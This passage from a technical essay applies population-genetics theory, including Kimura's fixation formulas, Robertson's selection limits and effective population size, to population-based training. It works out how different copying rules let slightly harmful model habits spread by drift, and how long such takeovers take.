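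*Evidence for Widespread Degradation of Gene Control Regions in Hominid Genomes* puts the effective population size at 10,000 to 30,000 for humans and chimpanzees and at 450,000 to 810,000 for the house mouse. For a mutation with s = −0.00001, the product of effective population size and the magnitude of s is 0.1 to 0.3 in humans and chimpanzees and 4.5 to 8.1 in mice, so selection would mostly remove the mutation from mice but have little effect on it in humans. The paper gives this as a possible reason why the DNA that controls genes is less well preserved in hominids than in mice and rats.

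The same holds for models: a 2% cost is nearly neutral among twenty of them and strongly selected against among two hundred.

### Breeders with small herds

A developer who repeatedly scores a few dozen models and copies the best is much like a breeder who repeatedly measures a few dozen animals and keeps the best. *A theory of limits in artificial selection* (Robertson, 1960) uses Kimura's earlier work to analyse how far such a breeding programme can get. In a small herd, chance fixes some undesirable genes before selection can fix the desirable alternatives, so the variation runs out and progress stops short of what was possible.

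Farm animals carry two copies of each gene, but Robertson's formula for the chance of fixation looks the same as the one above because Robertson defines s as the whole difference between animals with two copies of a gene and animals with none. For a given starting share, the chance again depends only on N times s.

A breeder never observes s directly, only measurements such as weight. Robertson therefore used an older formula of Haldane's to convert one into the other:

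s = i · a/σ

Here a is the effect of the gene on the measurement, and σ is the standard deviation of the measurement across the herd, including variation from causes other than the gene. The selection intensity, i, is how many standard deviations the average of the chosen parents is above the herd average. Keeping the best 40% gives an i of about 1, and keeping the best 6% gives about 2.

The same conversion gives a rough value of s for a model's habits. The rambling habit described in the first section lowered scores by half a percentage point on a test where luck alone gives scores a standard deviation of up to 1.9 points. If the models are otherwise equal and a breeder's rule keeps the better half (i = 0.8), s is about −0.21, and the habit is too harmful to be nearly neutral in a population of eight. If the models also differ in skill, so that their scores have a standard deviation of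 10 points, s is only −0.04 and the habit is well inside the nearly neutral range. The habit lowers scores by the same amount in both cases, but it has less influence on which models get copied when they also differ in skill.

Robertson also asked what fraction of the animals a breeder should keep. Keeping fewer makes selection more intense (a higher i) but leaves fewer parents (a lower N), which strengthens drift. The final limit depends on N times i, which is greatest when the breeder keeps half. With 100 animals measured, keeping 50 gives a product of about 40, keeping 20 gives 28 and keeping 6 gives 12.

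For a gene that lowers the measurement by a twentieth of a standard deviation, N times the size of s is 2 if the breeder keeps 50 animals and 0.6 if the breeder keeps 6. Very harsh selection can therefore make a slightly harmful trait nearly neutral. Harsh selection still brings faster gains at first, and Robertson's advice concerns only the programme's final result. The fraction kept matters less with many animals, because the limit then changes little over a wide range of fractions.

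Some later evidence supports this picture. *Family-based selection* (2025) simulated 100 generations of selection on many gene sites under different breeding schemes. A site's effect explained 81% of the variation in how often it reached fixation when the breeder chose individuals, but 7% when the breeder chose whole families of full siblings, which makes the effective population much smaller. Nearly 95% of all sites had reached fixation by the end, many of them regardless of their effect.

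*Genome-Wide Effects of Long-Term Divergent Selection* examined two lines that breeders had selected in opposite directions for dozens of generations. The effective population size was about 35, and the weakest of the genes already known to matter had an s of 0.19, so the product was 6.6. In simulations with these numbers, the favoured version always took over. According to the paper, selection and drift were probably more evenly matched for the many genes with smaller effects.

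The effects of nearly neutral genes can still add up. *The “New Synthesis”* (2022) describes Robertson's limit as the sum of slight biases in the fate of very many such genes, and says the theory fits breeding results remarkably well. By analogy, selection could steadily raise a model's overall score while having little control over any single habit that contributes to it.

The analogy fails in an important way because a program that copies whole models keeps all their traits together. Sexual reproduction shuffles genes, so a breeder can to some extent select on each one separately. Robertson lists genes that stay together as one of the theory's defects.

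### Drift does not raise the average

Drift changes how the carriers of a trait are distributed, but it doesn't make costly traits more common. Under drift alone, the expected share of carriers of a neutral trait stays constant.

If 100 separate populations of twenty models each start with one carrier of a neutral trait, 5% of all the models carry it. Each population eventually consists entirely of carriers or has none. On average, five populations end up with only carriers and 95 with none, so the overall share is still 5%.

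Selection then shifts this average. If the trait costs 2%, about 3.3 of the 100 populations end up with it instead of five. For weak selection, Kimura's formula is close to

u(p) ≈ p + N · s · p(1 − p)

The last part is N times the change that selection makes in the first generation. Robertson's version for animals uses 2N instead of N. If a population of 200 also starts with 5% carriers (ten models), selection has far more effect, and the trait takes over in about one in 6,000 runs.

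A small population is therefore worse than a large one at removing harmful traits. But in the basic model, a trait with a constant disadvantage is no more likely to reach the released model than it would be if that model were picked at random. If one of twenty separately trained models has the trait, a random pick will have it 5% of the time. With copying, the figure is 5% for a neutral trait and 3.3% for one with a 2% disadvantage.

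That comparison is fair only if the developer would pick a model at random. A developer who checked the twenty separate models for the trait could choose one of the nineteen without it. After fixation, every model in the population has the trait, so the developer no longer has that choice, and comparing the models with each other would not show anything unusual.

Robertson noticed that when chance decides the fate of many genes, breeding lines selected in the same way from the same herd reach very different limits. The differences are largest when the typical gene has about an even chance of fixation. The equivalent test for drift in population-based training would be to repeat a run several times and compare the final models, although later training could also make the runs differ.

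Combining populations can also recover some of what drift has lost. Robertson considered crossing two lines that have both reached their limit, then selecting again with twice the population. For genes whose effects simply add up, the expected limit is the same as if the breeder had used a herd of double the size from the beginning. Kimura's formula gives the same result for pooled models. Suppose two populations of twenty each have one carrier of a trait that costs 2%. The trait has a 3.3% chance of taking over each population. If the developer then pools them into one population of forty and lets copying continue, the trait has a 2.1% chance of taking over the whole population, the same as if all forty had been together from the start. Pooling helps because in most cases where one population has the trait, the other doesn't, so selection can act again on the difference.

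### When the test changes

So far s has been constant. In the last part of the 1962 paper, Kimura lets it vary at random from generation to generation, with an average s̄ and a variance V_s. For models, this could happen if each round used different test questions. A model that tends to write long answers might gain when the questions are hard and lose when there is a tight word limit. All carriers then do well or badly in the same round. This shared luck does not average out over the carriers, unlike luck that affects each model separately, which is part of ordinary drift.

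The average change is now M = s̄ · x(1 − x), and the variance gets a second term:

V = V_s · x²(1 − x)² + x(1 − x)/N

The second part is the old drift term, which shrinks as the population grows, but the first part does not shrink. If random changes in the test cancel out so that s̄ is zero, M is also zero and the solution is again u(p) = p, so the trait is as likely to take over as a neutral one.

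If s̄ is not zero, fluctuation weakens selection even in an enormous population. Kimura's example is a gene that starts at 1% and has an average advantage of one-tenth of V_s. With a constant advantage, it would be practically certain to take over a large enough population, but with the fluctuation its chance is about 3%. The same formula gives a gene with an average disadvantage of that size a chance of about 0.3%, whereas it would have no chance under constant selection. The worse of two types can therefore come to dominate through fluctuating selection alone, which answers a question Kimura asked in 1955.

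More recent work finds a larger effect, and the reason depends on how members compete. Meyer and Shnerb (2018), in *Noise-induced stabilization and fixation in fluctuating environment*, compare two kinds of competition. In the first, two random members meet and the winner replaces the loser, which is close to the binary tournament used in population-based training. In the second, a random member dies and the whole population competes to replace it. This resembles the variant studied by Borghi and colleagues, in which the score affects which model the program copies but not which one it overwrites.

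The second kind adds a term to the average change:

s · x(1 − x) + s² · x(1 − x)(1/2 − x)

The s² term favors whichever type is rare, because it is positive when carriers are in the minority and negative when they are in the majority. In a good round, a few carriers can fill a large share of the gaps left by removed models. In a bad round, they leave few copies but are removed no faster than other models. The s² term is negligible when s is small and constant, but if s swings widely around zero, the first term averages out and the s² term remains.

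The effect is large in big populations. Suppose s switches between +0.5 and −0.5, each spell lasts two generations on average, and a single member out of 10,000 carries the trait. Meyer and Shnerb's formulas give the trait about a 1.4% chance of taking over with pairwise contests and 5.3% with competition for gaps, compared with 0.01% for a neutral trait. The swings also prevent selection from reliably removing traits with larger average disadvantages. With pairwise contests, an average disadvantage of 2% still counts as weak in populations of up to roughly 2,000, compared with 50 without the swings.

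The pairwise result is compatible with Kimura's finding that a trait with an average s of zero does exactly as well as a neutral one, because different quantities average to zero in the two cases. Suppose a good round multiplies the number of carriers by 1.25. In Kimura's case, the matching bad round multiplies it by 0.75, so the expected number stays the same, although one round of each leaves fewer carriers than before. In Meyer and Shnerb's pairwise case, the bad round multiplies it by 0.8, so one round of each returns the number to where it started. A rare trait then gains on average, because the mean of 1.25 and 0.8 is above one. Which case fits a population of models depends on how its test varies, which someone would have to measure.

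Ashcroft, Altrock and Galla (2014), in *Fixation in finite populations evolving in fluctuating environments*, found that when a type's success depends on how common it is, switching between two environments can give a mutant a better chance of taking over than either environment alone.

Good timing can also help a costly trait take over. In *Rapid evolution can select for fitness tradeoffs in fluctuating environments* (2026), mutations that do well in one environment and badly in another take over far more often than mutations with the same average effect in both. Most of the successful ones appear near the start of a favourable period and are already common when it ends. *Adaptive tracking with antagonistic pleiotropy results in seemingly neutral molecular evolution* (2025) proposes an alternative to the neutral theory, based on mutations that help in the current environment but are harmful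 on average over many generations. The equivalent in training would be a habit that suits the current test and spreads before the developers switch to a test that penalises it.

For populations of eight or twenty models, ordinary drift will often hide these effects. According to *Taming the diffusion approximation through a controlling-factor WKB method* (2020), Kimura's neutral result holds when the typical swing in s, multiplied by the square root of N, is far below one. The swing must therefore be far below 0.35 for eight models and 0.22 for twenty. A small change in the mix of test questions would probably produce a swing that small for most habits. Replacing the test altogether might produce a larger one, particularly if the copying rule turns small differences in score into large differences in the number of copies.

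## How the copying rule sets the strength of drift

Kimura's formula uses a population size and a selection coefficient, s, and in population-based training both depend on the copying rule. The right population size usually differs from the number of models in the run, and the points a habit takes off a model's score have to be converted into s. Both values can be calculated for a simple case in which every model gets a new random score each round. Unless a source is named, the figures in this section come from such calculations, not from measurements on trained models.

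### Effective population size

Let n be the number of models that carry a given model's weights after one round, counting the model itself if it keeps them. A model that the program overwrites has n = 0 unless another model has copied it, one that is neither overwritten nor copied has n = 1, and one that keeps its weights and gains two copies has n = 3. The average of n is always 1 because the population size is fixed. The variance of n, V, measures how unevenly the round distributes copies among the models.

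Now pick two different models at random after the round. The number of ordered pairs with the same parent is the sum of n(n − 1) over the old population, which averages N · V. There are N(N − 1) ordered pairs in all, so two random models share a parent with probability V/(N − 1). In the Wright-Fisher model that probability is 1/N. The effective population size, Ne, is the size of the Wright-Fisher population with the same probability:

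Ne = (N − 1)/V

Rogers and Prügel-Bennett, in *Genetic Drift in Genetic Algorithm Selection Schemes* (1999), derived the same quantity in a different way. They showed that when scores don't affect copying, a population of N models loses a fraction V/(N − 1) of its variation each round, where V is the variance in the number of copies each model leaves. If every model leaves exactly one copy, V is zero and there is no drift.

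Experiments with genetic algorithms, a type of evolutionary algorithm, are consistent with this. Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini (2025), in *Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms*, gave all candidates the same score and counted the rounds until a population of 100 became uniform. Independent random draws, as in the Wright-Fisher model, took 205 rounds on average. A tournament scheme that entered every candidate in exactly two contests took 396 rounds, about twice as long, as expected from its V of about one half. A third scheme, which spaces its draws evenly, gives equally good candidates exactly one copy each, and none of its runs became uniform within 100,000 rounds.

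When scores differ, the first and third schemes give each candidate the same expected number of copies. Copying rules that select equally strongly can therefore cause drift at very different rates.

### Truncation and binary tournaments

Under the 20% truncation rule, a fifth of the models leave nothing and three-fifths leave one copy. Each model in the top fifth keeps its weights and gains one copy on average, though some gain none and others two or more. The average of n² is then 0.6 + 0.2 · (5 − 5/N), which gives

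V = 0.6 − 1/N

With twenty models, the variance in the number of copies each model leaves (V) is 0.55, and the effective population size (Ne) is about 35. With a hundred models, Ne is about 168. Drift is weaker than in a Wright-Fisher population of the same size because most models are neither copied nor replaced in each round.

Truncation still produces more drift than random copying of the same number of models would. If the program replaced a random fifth of twenty models with copies of random members, V would be 0.35 and Ne about 54. Truncation makes the number of copies per model more unequal because it copies only a few donors and never overwrites them.

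In a binary tournament, a model that outscores b of the others keeps its weights with probability b/(N − 1), and each of those b models draws it as an opponent with probability 1/(N − 1). Averaged over all ranks, V is exactly 1, so Ne is N − 1. About half the models lose their weights each round, compared with a fifth under truncation.

### From a lower score to fewer copies

Suppose that scores in a round follow a bell curve and that a trait lowers its carrier's score by *a* standard deviations. Lowering a carrier's score by *a* has the same effect as raising the cutoffs by *a* for that carrier, a convenient equivalence that Kimura and the geneticist James Crow published in 1978.

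The cutoff for the bottom fifth is 0.84 standard deviations below the average, where the height of the bell curve is 0.28. For a small cost, the carrier's chance of landing in the bottom fifth therefore rises from 0.2 to 0.2 + 0.28a. By symmetry, its chance of reaching the top fifth falls to 0.2 − 0.28a. The first change costs the carrier its own weights and the second costs it one expected copy, so

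s ≈ −0.56a

In a binary tournament, the expected number of copies is twice the chance of beating a random opponent. The difference between two scores has a standard deviation of √2, which gives s ≈ −0.564a. Because a model never draws itself as an opponent, s must be multiplied by N/(N − 1), which matters only in small populations.

Truncation and binary tournaments thus select about equally strongly in each round, but truncation causes less drift. The figures below come from Kimura's formula, with Ne replacing N in the exponents and a single carrier's starting share kept at 1/N. In a population of twenty under truncation, a trait that lowers performance by 0.02 standard deviations is 68% as likely to take over as a neutral trait. If the trait lowers performance by 0.1 standard deviations, that falls to about 9%. Under binary tournaments, the figures are 80% and 28%. In a population of a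 hundred, a trait with the smaller effect is about 9% as likely to take over as a neutral trait under truncation, and 27% as likely under tournaments.

With twenty models, a trait is nearly neutral if it lowers a model's score by less than about 0.05 standard deviations under truncation or 0.09 under tournaments. These drops are small. On the logic-puzzle test described earlier, luck gives scores a standard deviation of up to 1.9 points, so a drop of 0.1 standard deviations is at most about one extra wrong answer in 500.

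Jaderberg and colleagues found that truncation worked slightly better than binary tournaments for training image generators, and preliminary runs with Atari agents gave the same result. We would expect this if drift is weaker under truncation, but it is weak evidence because the final score also depends on how quickly good hyperparameters spread.

Copying a larger fraction of the models each round strengthens selection, but it strengthens drift faster, as harsh selection did in Robertson's herds. If the bottom fraction f copies the top fraction f, V is 3f − 1/N. With twenty models, a trait that lowers performance by 0.1 standard deviations is about 3% as likely to take over as a neutral trait when f is 0.1, 9% when f is 0.2, 12% when f is 0.25 and 23% when f is 0.4.

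### Spreading copies over more donors

Jaderberg and colleagues mention another possible rule, in which a weak model copies the highest-scoring member of the population. If the bottom fifth of a population of twenty models all do this, one donor gains four copies, V is 1 and Ne is 19. With a hundred models, the donor gains twenty copies, V is 4.2 and Ne is only about 24. Ne never exceeds about 25, however large the population, because the number of copies taken from the donor grows in proportion to the population size.

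Adding models therefore does little to reduce drift unless the number of donors also grows. Gulayeva and colleagues found a similar exception with one of their ranking schemes, which keeps the number of likely parents roughly fixed. With one of the scheme's settings, a population of 300 became uniform after 251 rounds, sooner than a population of 40, which took 353.

A common measure of selection schemes is the expected share of members left unselected, which Motoki calculates in *Calculating the Expected Loss of Diversity of Selection Schemes*. This measure does not reflect how the copies are divided among donors. In a hundred models under the 20% rule, the share is a fifth whether the twenty copies come from twenty donors or from one, but drift is about seven times as strong when they all come from one.

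Drift also becomes weaker if the program gives each overwritten model a different donor from the top fifth, instead of drawing donors independently. Each donor then gains exactly one copy, and V falls to 0.4. With twenty models, Ne rises from 35 to 48, while s stays the same. The chance that a trait that lowers performance by 0.1 standard deviations takes over falls from 9% of the neutral chance to about 3%. The change requires no extra training or evaluation.

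### Copying only after a clear difference

The t-test rule also draws a random opponent, but it allows the copy only if the opponent is clearly better. If a model copies an equally good opponent in 5% of comparisons, it stays unchanged in most rounds, and both drift and selection slow down.

Drift slows more than selection, falling to about a ninth of its strength in a binary tournament, while selection falls to about a quarter. A harmful trait changes the odds of a large gap between two scores proportionally more than the odds of a small one, so the few copies that pass the test depend more on the trait and less on chance. The table compares the rules in a population of twenty models.

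| Copying rule | V | Ne | Chance of takeover relative to a neutral trait, cost 0.02 | Same, cost 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Binary tournament | 1.00 | 19 | 80% | 28% |
| 20% truncation | 0.55 | 35 | 68% | 9% |
| 20% truncation, a different donor for each copy | 0.40 | 48 | 58% | 3% |
| t-test, 5% of equal comparisons pass | 0.11 | about 170 | 58% | 3% |

A trait's harm is measured in standard deviations of the score. For the t-test rule, the score is the average over ten episodes. The calculation assumes this average is normally distributed with a known standard deviation, which is slightly more favourable than a real t-test on ten episodes.

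The margin that Xu and colleagues require before replacing a language model's weights should have a similar effect. That effect is harder to calculate because their rule compares each model's score with the best in the population and sometimes copies an old checkpoint.

### Noise in the scores

Under truncation and binary tournaments, V stays the same when scores get noisier, because the program overwrites the same number of models however it ranks them. Noisier scores therefore do not speed up drift, but they do bring s closer to zero by widening the spread of the scores, just as differences in skill do.

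The rambling habit lowers a model's score by half a percentage point. The logic-puzzle test collects 458 answers per model. If the models are otherwise equally good and answer about 80% correctly, that drop is 0.27 standard deviations, and the habit has well under 1% of a neutral trait's chance of taking over a population of twenty under the 20% rule. If each evaluation used only 17 answers, the drop would be about 0.05 standard deviations, and the habit would have about a third of the neutral chance. A longer test can therefore partly substitute for a larger population. Quadrupling the number of answers doubles s, which shifts the balance between selection and drift about as much as doubling the number of models.

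With the t-test rule, more noise in the game also makes it harder for any opponent to pass the test, so real differences in skill lead to fewer copies.

Borghi and colleagues trained a much larger population of 500 networks to balance a pole on a moving cart, with copies of the top 20% replacing the bottom 20%. They varied the number of recent episodes over which they averaged each network's score. Longer averages made the scores less noisy, and the networks improved faster.

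All this assumes that the luck is new in each round. In the 2017 translation experiment, the program scored every model on the same fixed set of sentences. A model whose weights happen to suit those sentences will score well on them again in the next round, and so will its copies, until training changes their weights. Such luck can last within a lineage, as real skill does, and the lineage's other traits can spread along with it.

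### Updating one model at a time

The calculations so far assume that all models update at once in each round, but in practice each model decides whether to copy when its own turn comes. According to *On Steady-State Evolutionary Algorithms and Selective Pressure* (2021), much earlier experiments on genetic algorithms by Kenneth De Jong showed that drift was stronger when old and new members overlapped, and strongest when the algorithm produced one offspring at a time. Researchers then came to prefer replacing the whole population at once.

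According to Rogers and Prügel-Bennett, if each step replaces a random fraction G of a population's N members with copies of random ones, the population loses about (2 − G)/N of its variation for every N copies made. The loss rises from 1/N when all members are replaced at once to about 2/N in the Moran model, which replaces one member at a time. Drift is stronger in the Moran model because chance affects how long each member survives as well as how many copies it leaves, whereas members that are all replaced at once survive equally long.

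They also simulated a simple task, finding a string of 96 ones, with populations of 50 and weak selection. Averaged over 10,000 runs, all versions improved at the same rate at first, but the version with single replacements lost its variation fastest and ended with a lower average score. The replacement method can also change the strength of selection. *Tournament versus Fitness Uniform Selection* cites a finding that tournaments of two select about twice as strongly when an algorithm replaces members singly.

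In the binary tournament used in population-based training, N turns in which models update one at a time produce as much drift and selection as one simultaneous round. In each of these turns, one model draws an opponent, both get new scores, and the first model copies the opponent if it loses. This one-at-a-time version is a Moran process with some turns in which nothing happens, so the exact Moran formula applies, with r equal to a carrier's chance of beating a non-carrier divided by its chance of losing. With twenty models, the formula gives 80% and 28% of a neutral trait's chance of taking over for the two disadvantages in the table.

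The strength of drift is harder to calculate under truncation because each new score is compared with older scores of the other models. A model that gets one lucky score stays in the top fifth until its next evaluation and can be copied several times before then. A lucky model can also be copied several times in a simultaneous round, so drift should be about as strong there.

Old scores can also put models in the wrong order, since training continues after the evaluation. *Comparison Patrols on Drifting Orders* (2026) studies selection from outdated rankings, using "drift" to mean changes in the true ranking rather than chance in which models are copied. For truncation, the number of wrong choices is at most the square root of the number of pairs in the wrong order. If d models are wrongly in the top group, each is in the wrong order relative to each of the d models that should have been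 there, which makes at least d² wrong pairs. With nine wrong pairs among twenty models, up to three of the four donors could be wrong in the worst case, so the bound offers little reassurance for such a small group.

### Softmax copying

Borghi and colleagues analyse the softmax rule from Eicher's simulation, which uses the size of the scores as well as their order. They write α instead of β for the strength of selection, and in the basic version α is 1. During each interval, every model is due for replacement with probability τ, regardless of its score.

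When τ = 1, the whole population is replaced together, and the rule is the Wright-Fisher model with selection. If the m carriers of a trait all score c points less than the N − m others, each carrier has e^(−αc) times the weight of a non-carrier. This ratio is the 1 + s of the Wright-Fisher model, and the N models draw independently, as that model requires. The match is exact if training between copies doesn't add or remove the trait and scores don't differ in any other way.

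For a small cost, s is about −αc. Biologists use the same approximation. In *Background selection in recombining genomes*, fitness falls exponentially with the value of a trait, and a gene that shifts the trait by a fixed amount has a nearly constant selection coefficient.

The choice of α can therefore affect the outcome more than the trait does. The rambling habit lowers the score by half a percentage point, so c = 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. With α = 1, s is −0.005 and the habit takes over a population of twenty about 90% as often as a neutral trait. With α = 100, the value that Borghi and colleagues use in their simple numerical examples, s is −0.39 and the habit has practically no chance of taking over by drift if the models are otherwise equal.

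When models also differ in score for other reasons, those differences do not change s under this rule, but a high α then concentrates the copies on a few lucky models. If luck gives the scores a standard deviation of σ in a large population, Ne is roughly N · e^(−(ασ)²), which is only 37% of N at ασ = 1. Selection is strongest relative to drift at ασ ≈ 0.7, where Ne times the size of s is about 0.43 · N · a, with a again the drop in score from the trait, in standard deviations. The same product is 0.56 · N · a for binary tournaments and about 0.93 · N · a for truncation. Even a well-tuned softmax rule is therefore worse at keeping out slightly harmful traits than either of these rules, which use only the ranking.

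Drift is even stronger relative to selection when fewer models update at a time. As τ approaches zero, the rule becomes a Moran process, which has twice as much drift per N copies as updating all models together, but the same selection. In a population of twenty with otherwise equal scores, a trait with s = −0.05 has about a third of a neutral trait's chance of takeover when all models update together, and 59% of that chance when they update one at a time. Borghi and colleagues suggest also making low scorers more likely to be replaced, which, for small differences in score, would double selection and leave drift almost unchanged.

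### What the infinite-population theorem leaves out

The main theorem of Borghi and colleagues shows that, over any fixed stretch of time, the distribution of weights and hyperparameters across the population approaches the solution of an equation with no randomness as N grows and τ shrinks. The theorem assumes that copying follows the softmax rule, that training is a simplified form of gradient training with constant random noise, and that the loss and score functions do not change too abruptly.

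The proof pairs each real model with an imaginary one that has the same training noise but copies from the limiting distribution instead of from the other models. It shows that the two stay close on average. The bound on the gap between them shrinks as N grows, at a rate that depends on the number of weights and hyperparameters, but it increases exponentially with time. The theorem is therefore of little use for a long run with eight large networks.

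The limit also removes drift by construction. If 5% of the models carry a neutral trait, one Wright-Fisher round typically changes that share by 4.9 percentage points when N is 20 and by 0.07 points when N is 100,000. Such changes can still add up to a takeover in a huge population, but this takes a number of rounds comparable to N. The theorem fixes the number of rounds before letting N grow, so the run ends long before drift could produce a takeover.

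In the limiting equation, a neutral trait that starts in 5% of the models stays at 5%, and a harmful one declines but never disappears. The neutral trait's share does stay at 5% when averaged over many runs, but not in any single run.

Numerical tests by Borghi and colleagues are consistent with this. They simulated populations of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 over ten copying rounds and found less randomness in the larger ones. They leave finite populations to future work.

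Another of their theorems shows that the average hyperparameters approach the best values if α is high enough. But in a finite population, a high α also reduces Ne. A developer who sets α high with eight or sixteen models could end up with whichever model was luckiest in an early round.

### Traits that affect which models are replaced

Under all these rules, a carrier and a non-carrier with the same score are equally likely to be copied or overwritten. Pecho and colleagues show how much changes when they are not. For example, copies of their "replacers" always overwrite a non-carrier.

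A lone replacer gains nothing from this, because there are no other carriers it could have overwritten. With i carriers among N members, the number of carriers is (N − 1)/(N − i) times as likely to rise as to fall. That ratio is 1 for a single carrier and N − 1 when one non-carrier remains, so replacers are almost impossible to displace once they are common. In a population of eight, an otherwise neutral replacer could reproduce at a 27% lower rate and still take over as often as an ordinary neutral mutant; in a population of a hundred, the rate could be 16% lower. In the larger population, a reduction that large would normally put a trait far outside the nearly neutral range.

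A model in population-based training does not control which checkpoint the program overwrites, so an ordinary habit such as rambling cannot work this way. A habit could do so if scores came from matches between members. Pecho and colleagues show that neutral replacers have the same chance of takeover as players in a simple game, in which carriers score 1 against everyone and non-carriers score 1 against each other but 0 against carriers. A habit that spoils an opponent's play without affecting other carriers would fit this game. The harm it does to a model tested alone would then poorly predict its chance of spreading, because each new carrier lowers the scores of the models without it.

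## How long a takeover takes

A trait that would eventually spread to every model does so only if training lasts long enough. A run of population-based training may have a few hundred rounds, and some runs have fewer than a hundred copies in total.

Kimura and Ohta (1969), in *The Average Number of Generations until Fixation*, worked out the average duration of a takeover. They counted only the cases in which the variant does take over, since most new variants disappear. Crutchfield and Whalen (2010), in *Structural Drift*, restate the results for a neutral trait and also give the average time until loss. With one set of weights per model and a starting share p, the two averages in rounds are

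takeover: −2Ne · (1 − p) · ln(1 − p) / p

loss: −2Ne · p · ln(p) / (1 − p)

where Ne is the effective population size and ln is the natural logarithm. The original formulas have 4Ne because they are for organisms with two copies of each gene. *Deeply divergent archaic mitochondrial genome provides lower time boundary for African gene flow into Neanderthals* makes the same change from 4 to 2 for mitochondrial DNA, which children inherit only from their mother.

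If the trait starts in a single model of a large population, the takeover formula gives about 2Ne rounds. Under the 20% truncation rule with scores that are pure luck, Ne is about 35 for twenty models and 76 for forty-five, so a neutral takeover takes about 67 or 151 rounds. A trait that half the models already carry still takes 69% of 2Ne rounds, because its share drifts up and down before it reaches 0% or 100%.

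Traits disappear much faster than they take over. For a trait carried by one model, the second formula gives an average time to loss of about 11 rounds in a population of twenty and 13 in a population of forty-five. A few long-lasting traits raise these averages. With twenty models, about half of such single-carrier traits are gone within four rounds.

### Counting ancestors

Tracing the models' ancestry backwards also gives the takeover time. If a neutral trait starts in one model and takes over, every model then descends from that one, so the takeover lasts as long as it takes for a single original line to replace all the others. Mano (2008), in *Duality, Ancestral and Diffusion Processes in Models with Selection*, shows that the two times have the same distribution.

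Two random models share a parent in the previous round with probability 1/Ne. If k separate lines remain, there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs that could merge, so the average wait for the next merger is about 2Ne/(k(k − 1)) rounds. Adding these waits from k = N down to k = 2 gives

2Ne · (1 − 1/N)

For the ten models with meaningless scores in the first section, Ne is 18 and the sum is 32.4, which agrees with the 32 rounds calculated there. For twenty and forty-five models, the sum is about 66 and 149 rounds. These are slightly less than Kimura and Ohta's approximation, but the difference matters little compared with the variation between runs. Kimura (1970), in *The length of time required for a selectively neutral mutant to reach fixation*, found that the standard deviation of a neutral takeover time is 54% of its average, or about 80 rounds for forty-five models, with a long tail of slow cases.

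The last merger takes the longest because only one pair of lines is left to merge. The average wait is Ne rounds, about half of the total time.

Binary tournaments are quicker because they cause more drift per round. They take about 36 rounds with twenty models and 86 with forty-five.

### Costly traits are not slower

Harmful traits that do take over spread somewhat faster than neutral ones, even though selection works against them the whole way. On average, they take exactly as long as traits that help by the same amount.

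Whitehead, Wilke and colleagues (2008), in *The look-ahead effect of phenotypic mutations*, give the formula for organisms with one copy of each gene. On its way to takeover, a trait with selection coefficient s spends an average time at each share y of

(1 − e^(−2Ne·s·y)) · (1 − e^(−2Ne·s·(1−y))) / (s · (1 − e^(−2Ne·s)) · y(1 − y))

and the sum over all shares from 0 to 1 is the takeover time. Replacing s with −s multiplies the top and the bottom by the same factor, e^(2Ne·s), so the result is unchanged. As s approaches zero, the expression becomes 2Ne at every share. A neutral trait on its way to takeover therefore spends as much time, on average, between 10% and 20% as between 80% and 90%.

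Takeo Maruyama and Motoo Kimura explained the symmetry in 1974 by looking at the process in reverse. They showed that a trait that eventually takes over needs as long to rise from one share of the population to another as it would need to fall between those shares if it were eventually lost. When a harmful trait falls from nineteen carriers out of twenty to none, the models without it grow from one to twenty, and they have the advantage. The harmful trait's rise therefore takes as long as the rise of its better rival would.

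Selection removes most harmful traits that stay rare for long, so those that take over are mostly the ones that spread quickly by chance.

When a harmful trait does take over, it does so faster than a neutral trait, but the difference is small if the trait is nearly neutral. The takeover is 5% shorter when Ne times the size of s is 1, 16% shorter when it is 2 and 45% shorter when it is 5. In a population of twenty under truncation, a trait that lowers the score by 0.1 standard deviations takes over in about 57 rounds, compared with 67 for a neutral trait, but is only 9% as likely to take over at all. The protection against harmful traits therefore comes almost entirely from their low chance of taking over.

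The symmetry has known exceptions. *The effects of weak selection on neutral diversity at linked sites* describes cases in which weak selection lengthens takeovers, but they depend on how a gene acts in an organism with one copy of each version, which has no equivalent in a network. The exception in De Sanctis, Krukov and de Koning (2017), *Allele Age Under Non-Classical Assumptions*, is more relevant. They computed exact times for populations with frequent mutation and found that, even without this effect, slightly harmful variants could take about 23% longer to disappear than neutral ones. For twenty models under truncation, their high mutation rate corresponds to training that adds or removes the trait in a given model about once every 70 rounds. Ordinary habits may well change that often when thousands of training steps separate the rounds, and then the symmetry is only a rough guide.

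### The half-life of selection

Robertson asked a related question about breeding: how long does selection take to achieve half of what it ever will? The starting point is that drift steadily removes the variation that selection needs. In a herd of N animals with two copies of each gene, a fraction 1/(2N) of the variation disappears every generation. If selection is weak, its effect per generation shrinks at the same rate, and half of its total effect has occurred after t generations, where

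e^(−t/(2N)) = 1/2

This gives t = 1.4N. A population of models loses a fraction 1/Ne of its variation per round, so the half-life of the variation is Ne · ln 2, or about 0.69Ne, rounds. Under truncation, the half-life is 24 rounds for twenty models and 53 for forty-five.

Robertson could not solve the equations for strong selection and worked out some cases on a desk calculator, which could handle herds of up to five animals. In these cases, stronger selection shortened the half-life, so the simple formula probably gives an upper limit on it.

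The half-life is useful because selection can lower a costly trait's average share long before any takeover is complete. In a population of forty-five models, weak selection has had about 93% of its eventual effect after 200 rounds.

### Real runs

The image-generation experiment in the original paper by Jaderberg and colleagues had forty-five members and 200 copying decisions. If the scores had been pure luck, a neutral takeover would have taken 149 rounds on average, which is shorter than the run. Mano gives the probability that a population has a single ancestor after any given time. For this experiment, that probability is about 79% after 200 rounds, so about one run in five would end with two or more original lines.

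The models actually differed in quality, especially early on. Jaderberg and colleagues report that the learning curves and learning rates levelled off about halfway through. If scores after that point differed mainly by luck, drift acted for about 100 rounds, and there was about a 31% chance that one model from the midpoint became the ancestor of all the final ones.

The translation experiment also had 200 copying decisions, but with thirty-two members and the stricter t-test rule. If equally good opponents pass the test 5% of the time, the effective population size (Ne) is about 280 and a neutral takeover takes about 540 rounds. The chance that some line replaces all the others within the run is then only about 5%. A cautious copying rule limits drift, but it also slows the removal of harmful traits. By the end of this run, selection would have had only half of its eventual effect on a slightly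 harmful trait.

For runs in which copying happens irregularly, it is easier to count copies than rounds. *Self-loops in evolutionary graph theory* gives an exact formula for a Moran population in which each copy overwrites a different member. For a neutral trait in one carrier, it reduces to an average of

(N − 1)² copies

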